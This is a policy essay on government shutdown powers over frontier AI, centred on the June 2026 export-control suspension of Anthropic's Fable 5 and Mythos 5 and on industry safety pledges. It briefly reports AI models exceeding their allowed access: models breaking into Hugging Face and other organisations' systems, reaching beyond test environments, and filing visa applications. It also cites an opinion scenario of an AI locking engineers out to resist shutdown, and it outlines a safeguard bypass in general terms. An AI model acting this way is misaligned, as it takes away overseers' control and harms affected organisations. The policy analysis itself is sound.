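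Someone then has to decide which result means "stop". Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that threatens a catastrophe, defined by the same damage and casualty figures as in California's SB 53, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No benchmark directly measures whether a model poses that threat, so officials would have to infer it from tests of hacking or biology, and the developer could dispute every step. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable with today's methods, but he would still rather the government decide than the companies.

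## The case against a government shutdown power, and how one was used in June 2026

Opponents of a government shutdown power fear that officials would act on poor information, or for reasons that have little to do with safety. The US government used such a power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

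### Vague powers and honest mistakes

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified. They cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Such widespread alarm can lead legislators to approve a broad power before anyone has debated its limits. Lawmakers continued to introduce bills that month. McEachran mentions an AI Emergency Button Act, which Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced on 24 September.

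Better drafting could fix much of this, but officials would still depend on reports they may not be able to check. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

When serious dangers are rare, many alarms will be false. Suppose officials receive 1,000 reports of ways to get around models' safeguards, and 20 of them are serious. Reviewing them in a hurry, the officials correctly flag 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag 18 serious reports and 98 harmless ones, so if every flag led to a shutdown, about 84% of the shutdowns would be mistakes.

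The power could still be worth having. If a mistaken shutdown costs $50 million and a missed danger costs $1 billion, the 98 mistakes cost $4.9 billion and the 18 correct decisions save $18 billion. A second, independent review of equal accuracy would cut the flagged reports from 116 to about 26, of which 16 would be serious. The risk of error is therefore a good reason to require a second review and start with mild measures, but a weaker reason to reject the power altogether.

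### Favours and punishments

An official who can stop a company's main product can ask the company for other things in return for leaving it alone. The official doesn't have to order a shutdown, because the company knows it could happen. The official can also stop one company's model over a fault and overlook the same fault in a friendlier company's model. Courts would struggle to detect either kind of abuse, because the government can say its reasons are secret.

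Published criteria that apply to every developer would make favouritism easier to spot, but would not eliminate it, because someone still has to judge whether a particular model meets them.

### Hospitals, businesses and speech

Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that hospitals increasingly design an off switch for an AI tool before they launch it. A hospital that switches off its own tool can choose when to do so and have staff ready, whereas a government order could stop the same model at every hospital at once, however busy the wards are. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about businesses under the AI Kill Switch Act. But hospitals need a backup anyway, because a technical fault or a company's own decision can also make a model unavailable without warning.

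A shutdown power also gives the government control over a medium of speech. People use chatbots to research, write and argue. China's internet regulator can already halt a service over forbidden text. American courts are hostile to government restraints on speech before publication. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel found that export licensing of encryption source code was such a restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

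Officials could defend an order to disable one capability, such as hacking, much more easily than an order to shut down the whole model. An order against hacking has nothing to do with users' opinions, but a full shutdown also stops people from using the model for essays and legal advice.

### Slowing useful technology

Some critics oppose compulsory brakes altogether. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, argues that the bill would slow innovation and harm both competition and security. The bill's direct duties would apply only to very large companies, which would exclude most start-ups. But a start-up whose product relies on one of those companies' models would still lose the product when the model was stopped.

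The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a scenario it treats as science fiction, in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. If this did happen, a legal power to shut the AI down would add little, because the government's order would go to the same locked-out engineers. A compulsory switch could also create a new danger if attackers gained control of it, which is Nvidia's objection to switches in chips.

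### The warning about Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters to block dangerous requests. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those filters before the release.

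Researchers at Amazon then found a way round them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells its own models. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, dates Jassy's call to Thursday 11 June.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a similar account that an official gave to Axios. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both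 accounts could be true, since a company might well refuse to withdraw a new product on such evidence.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national could use either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer writes in *License to model* (2026) that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

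By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people can also disguise their location, and that an American user could forward the model's answers abroad. The export control therefore took the models away from Americans at home, whom export law is not meant to restrict.

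### Was using the model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Officials have often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No one had previously used one to bar every foreign national from an AI model.

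Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that could reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter covered Canadian software engineers as well as Chinese intelligence officers, although the second rule fits the engineers much less well.

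A harder legal question is whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

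The government could argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. It could also argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second argument weak, because export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though experts can laboriously recover source code from it.

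Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, thought the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard analysis, written after the letter became public, was more sceptical. No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented the company.

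### How strong was the evidence?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks described this as making a cyberweapon operable.

Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order withheld only help that a Chinese hacker could already get from a Chinese model.

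Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the government has not published its own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, and that he named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although officials may have had evidence they could not disclose.

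### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government held intense daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. There were around 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Organisations that defend critical infrastructure therefore got the more dangerous version back before the public got the version with filters.

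Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

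The main technical change in the restored Fable 5 was a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside official testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this extended existing cooperation. But a dispute about one narrow bypass had led to commitments about future models, and no statute limited what officials could ask for. Critics of discretionary power have good reason to worry about that kind of bargaining, even if each commitment is sensible.

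Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how little effort an attack then requires
- how easily someone could find the technique

According to Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June.

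### What users lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users regained access on 1 July, a day after the controls ended, but customers who used the model through the big cloud companies waited longer. In Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion says that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Legion had been able to use the model for only three days before losing access, so it had either adopted the model very quickly or overstated the damage.

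Other businesses had to find out where they were using the models. A sales tool might call Fable 5 automatically, even if nobody in the company had chosen that model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to trace these connections and to check their contracts and internal rules before switching to another model.

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, which limited the harm, so the episode is a mild test of the argument from dependence. An order against a model that hospitals had used for a year, with no similar model to replace it, could do far more damage.

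Security teams had a stronger complaint, because they lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". If other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do, attackers lost very little in that time.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagrees that the order was a switch aimed at Europe and thinks it may have reflected a genuine security concern. A European hospital choosing a supplier may care less about the motive than about the overnight loss of access.

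### The June order and the four questions

The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from using two models, but in practice it ended all customers' use of them. It did not prohibit training, or use by Anthropic's American staff. That gap became important a month later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, because restricting who may use a model does little about a model that escapes from its own developer.

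A company's private report led the government to act in June 2026, and officials say they made their own assessment. They published no threshold, so other developers could not tell what would bring the same action against them. R Street complains that the government took no similar action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 had the same capability.

Lutnick signed the letter, and Anthropic's engineers carried out the order. Kessler said other departments did not review the decision and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, so a company's request to export a single item can receive more scrutiny than this order, which shut down two models worldwide.

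Users could see that the models were gone, but officials announced no audit of the shutdown. CAISI did test the new filter. Nobody has shown publicly that the 18-day shutdown prevented an attack, which would be hard to prove even if it had.

The order was a fast brake, taking the government from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day and a half, most of it before the letter was sent. The order was also crude, because a new filter eventually resolved the dispute and Anthropic could have built one while the model was running.

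### What each side concludes

The administration took the episode as evidence that its existing powers are enough. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary early-access arrangements that President Trump set up on 2 June. He did not think more regulation meant more national security.

OpenAI had apparently understood this already. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Sam Altman said the process was not quite "optimal". Supporters of a shutdown power can accurately call this successful deterrence, and opponents can just as accurately say that officials now control releases without a law or a written order.

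Opponents also point to the government's history with Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. None of this proves retaliation, and the government restored access within three weeks. But outsiders can't rule out retaliation, because the government kept its reasons secret and had a known grudge against the company. R Street warns that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient.

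Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote on X that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. But Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the ban on foreign users "cartoonish". Kahn (2026) quotes both posts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic objected to how the government used its power but accepted that some such power should exist. On the night of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had written much the same two days before the order. He wanted third-party testing first, and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic still wanted officials to have the power to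 block a product just after losing its best one, so the June order is poor evidence for leaving that power with developers alone.

Members of Congress from both parties raised concerns at the July hearing. Democrat Gregory Meeks criticised governing by private letter, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set the standards and the process.

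### Would a statute have done better?

Rasser proposes the most detailed alternative. He wants a publicly funded, independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms, so that neither a minister nor the industry can easily control it. For an urgent threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the specific claim, using what it had learned from testing the model before release, and could then issue a temporary order. A narrow bypass would normally lead to a patch and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

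Under that plan, officials who received Amazon's report on 11 June would have had until 14 June to test it. If they had confirmed Anthropic's findings, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on while the company built its filter.

| | June directive | AI Kill Switch Act | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must officials establish? | No published test | That a covered incident has occurred | That a specific threat is credible |
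| Who else takes part? | No required review by other departments | The commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence advise | Independent evaluators validate the finding |
| How narrow must the order be? | No stated limit | Proportionate | Matched to the severity of the threat |
| How can the company object? | Seek a licence, negotiate or sue | Ask for reconsideration or go to a federal appeals court | Go to court |
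| When does it end? | "Until further notice" | No expiry date | It lapses if officials miss their deadlines |
| Who learns the reasons? | The letter was private and gave none | Congress receives a report | The public receives unclassified findings |

The AI Kill Switch Act would clearly improve on the June procedure by defining what triggers government action and letting a company take its case to a judge. Export control law, by contrast, exempts most Commerce Department decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so Legion had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers.

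The bill only partly answers the opponents. A political appointee would still make the decision, the order would take effect before any judge saw it, and it could last indefinitely. Independent validation and an expiry date would do more to reduce mistakes and would make it harder to keep an order in place out of a grudge.

The bill would also leave in place the export control power used in June, because it amends the Homeland Security Act, not export control law. Its list of incidents does not include a bypass like the one Amazon found. Officials who received a similar report could therefore send another private letter, unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against AI models.

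## What forums of companies and governments have produced

Congress has not written rules for stopping a frontier model, so American safeguards have mostly come from meetings between company leaders and officials. Britain, South Korea, France and the EU have held such meetings too. Since 2023 these meetings have produced many promises to test models, publish safety plans and share warnings. Companies have less often promised to hold back or shut down a dangerous model, and they have done so in Seoul, Brussels and Paris but not in Washington.

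### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden's officials began talks with the leading developers in May 2023. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. They agreed to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to guard unreleased model weights against theft and to let outsiders report flaws. The remaining promises were to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms such as bias, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer.

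A company could keep all eight promises and still release a model that had done badly in its tests, because no promise required it to halt after a bad result. The promise to protect model weights came closest to helping with a shutdown, since nobody can switch off a stolen copy. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

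Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

In October 2023, Biden turned part of the testing promise into a legal duty. His Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. American legislators still use that threshold. An executive order let Biden impose the duty quickly, but it also let President Trump revoke it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

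### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed meetings on AI between September and December 2023. The first was on 13 September, the day after Brad Smith of Microsoft testified publicly about safety brakes. More than 60 senators came to hear Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang and Bill Gates, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers.

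Schumer asked everyone in the room whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every hand went up. The question didn't specify what role, so someone who wanted a licensing agency and someone who wanted more research money could both say yes. Musk told reporters afterwards that the industry needed a referee.

The format drew complaints from both parties. Senators could listen but not question the guests directly, and the public could not watch. Josh Hawley did not attend, objecting that the Senate had invited the largest technology companies to advise it in private. At his own committee's hearing the day before, a law professor and an Nvidia scientist had contradicted Smith, and their remarks are still publicly available.

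The later meetings were smaller and covered subjects from elections to copyright. The eighth dealt with catastrophic risks. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. On safety, they asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before a model's release. They proposed no shutdown requirement and set no deadline. Congress has passed no law on frontier models since.

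### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to get rival governments to agree that frontier AI posed serious risks at all, and it succeeded. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States and China, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and put particular responsibility on developers.

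The declaration included no way to slow or stop an AI system, and its practical results came from agreements made around it. Before the summit, Britain asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test models before and after release. Britain and the United States set up institutes to do this testing. The summit also led to the series of expert reports that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

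In Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea asked the companies for much more. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to assess the severe risks of its models, set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

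This was the first brake that developers from several continents had accepted together, and it covered development as well as release. But each company would set its own threshold. If a model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, a company with a threshold of 1% would have to hold it back, while one with a threshold of 5% could release it without breaking its commitment. Most companies have since described their thresholds in terms of abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, which makes the thresholds even harder to compare.

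The Seoul text suggested that companies consult their home governments about thresholds where appropriate, but it gave governments no power to reject a threshold. It also had no exception for cases where a rival releases a dangerous model, though some companies later added one to their own frameworks. The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

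By then the American government had changed its view of the summits' purpose. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled a year later in New Delhi that Vice President J.D. Vance had used his Paris speech to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration. MeriTalk describes a similar shift in the New Delhi text of February 2026, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". No summit in the series has gone further than Seoul on halting a model.

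### How Europe drafted its code of practice

In the EU, the legislation came first. During negotiations over the AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the most general models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final Act has binding duties for those models, and a code of practice explains how developers can meet them. Because the Act had already settled that there would be duties, the companies could argue only about what those duties meant.

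Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, which began in September 2024. They included developers, academics, campaigners and officials from the member states. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts before the final version.

The chairs changed which dangers a developer must always examine. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, kept four. Automated research no longer had its own category, and discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider. Civil rights groups objected to the change on discrimination.

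Trade groups for the developers opposed compulsory outside testing, but the chairs kept the requirement. Under the final text, a developer must bring in independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could excuse many developers, because there are few qualified evaluators.

The code also contains a brake, which requires a developer to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept and to go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must reduce the risk before continuing, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The developer still sets its own level, as under the Seoul commitments, but it must send its framework to the AI Office, which can ask questions and, since August 2026, enforce the Act behind the code. The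 code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal mainly affects how it proves compliance.

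Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that the developers had received special treatment. The companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far fewer chances to discuss the text. The complaint is convincing, but it is less clear how much the companies gained, because they lost the argument over outside testing and several had never wanted a halt clause backed by a regulator.

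### Testing agreements and the order of 2 June

American officials have mainly relied on agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024, letting the Commerce Department's testing institute examine their models before and after release. The institute, now called CAISI, later reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The same day it signed with CAISI, Microsoft signed an agreement covering more subjects with Britain's AI Security Institute. At the time, the White House was drafting an executive order on vetting AI models.

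Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to a frontier model during a 30-day window before release. Developers choose whether to participate and what to do with the results. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 31 March and CAISI finds a way round the model's safeguards on 20 March. CAISI can warn the company and other officials, but neither its agreement with the company nor the order lets it postpone the release.

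Officials can still use what they learn. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early access does not itself let officials slow or stop a system, but it supplies evidence to officials who can do so by other means. This makes it riskier for a company to cooperate, because the tests it volunteers for could lead to an order against its product.

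### The Accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came together in about a week. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg had at the state dinner for President Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing that report and one by Politico, reports that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped shape the text.

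Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

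1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

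Mascellino links the wording about breaking into systems to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

None of the four layers is a brake. A board committee could decide to fix a problem by stopping the model, but it could equally choose a software patch. The text contains no threshold, penalty or date, and officials have no part in any of the layers. It is weaker on halting than the commitments Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had made at Seoul two years earlier, but stronger on checking, since the Seoul text did not require an auditor or a board committee.

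Some companies had already taken several of these steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's (2026) Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the reporters that the accord balanced room for innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard thought only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

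The signatories disagreed about how final it was. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start. Trump called it "morally binding", but earlier the same day he had promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for guardrails.

#### The task force and its 120 days

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work out the federal government's role. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks among its members. The force was also meant to prevent overregulation, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP report. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Scott Kupor, Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson, who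 heads the Federal Trade Commission, are vice chairs.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counted from that day, the clock ends on 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's council of science advisers to report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and risks in "model control and accountability". A proposal on shutdown seems to fit most naturally in the third category.

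*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a group on the Accord. Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways round safeguards. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

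That warning has a little more legal force than the Accord, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that announced an auditor it had never hired could face a case for the false statement, but one that openly abandoned its promise might not.

#### The deadlines of December and January

On 3 December the task force met all six companies and put dates on the Accord's promises. The White House published them that evening, and Stan lists them:

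| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the Accord |

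Dates make the promises easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. The quality of the work will be harder to judge. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House describes the standards due in January as "minimum internal standards" in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If each company writes its own, an auditor could truthfully report that six companies had met six different standards, some very low.

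A brake is most likely to appear in the plan for technical controls. According to the same statement, these controls should keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". A company could reasonably include a tested shutdown among them, as OpenAI has already done with its research jobs, but it could also meet the deadline by offering only better monitoring.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

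President Macron took up the subject again on 9 November. About 50 people joined the talks in Paris or online, including heads of government, company leaders and researchers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Macron asked for independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability from developers for what they build.

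Six countries and ten companies signed the resulting text. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the French presidency's official version. The Dutch foreign ministry's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes the argument that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms. They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak.

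Neither Seoul nor Paris produced a complete safety brake. At Seoul the companies agreed on when to hold back a model, though each set its own thresholds, but they did not promise a tested way to shut one down. They made that promise in Paris, without agreeing on when a model should be shut down.

Another problem is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the Accord, but Microsoft had not. Of the leading American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so a government could not use either text to hold the whole industry to one set of promises.

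### Do companies use forums to weaken or delay law?

Many critics think companies attend such meetings to weaken or delay laws. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding test for it. The rules must consistently serve the industry at the public's expense, and the industry must have intended and brought about that result. Under this test, a company's taking part in a meeting or liking a rule is not enough to show capture.

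In AI, the accusation takes two opposite forms. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company wanted rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Critics of the Accord think the companies want no binding rules at all. Either could be true of a particular company. A developer with a big compliance department may benefit from an expensive licence requirement, while one that gives its weights away has more to gain if no licence is required.

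#### What researchers have found

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy and combined their answers with earlier research on capture. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals too heavily over others. They described several ways in which companies gain influence:

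| Channel | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar pressure | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
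| Media capture | Influencing what the press reports | 7 |

The study is useful as a list of things to look for but weaker as proof. Its 17 interviews record what informed people believe, and the number who mention a channel does not measure how much any law changed. Measuring that would require comparing drafts of a law from before and after companies lobbied on it.

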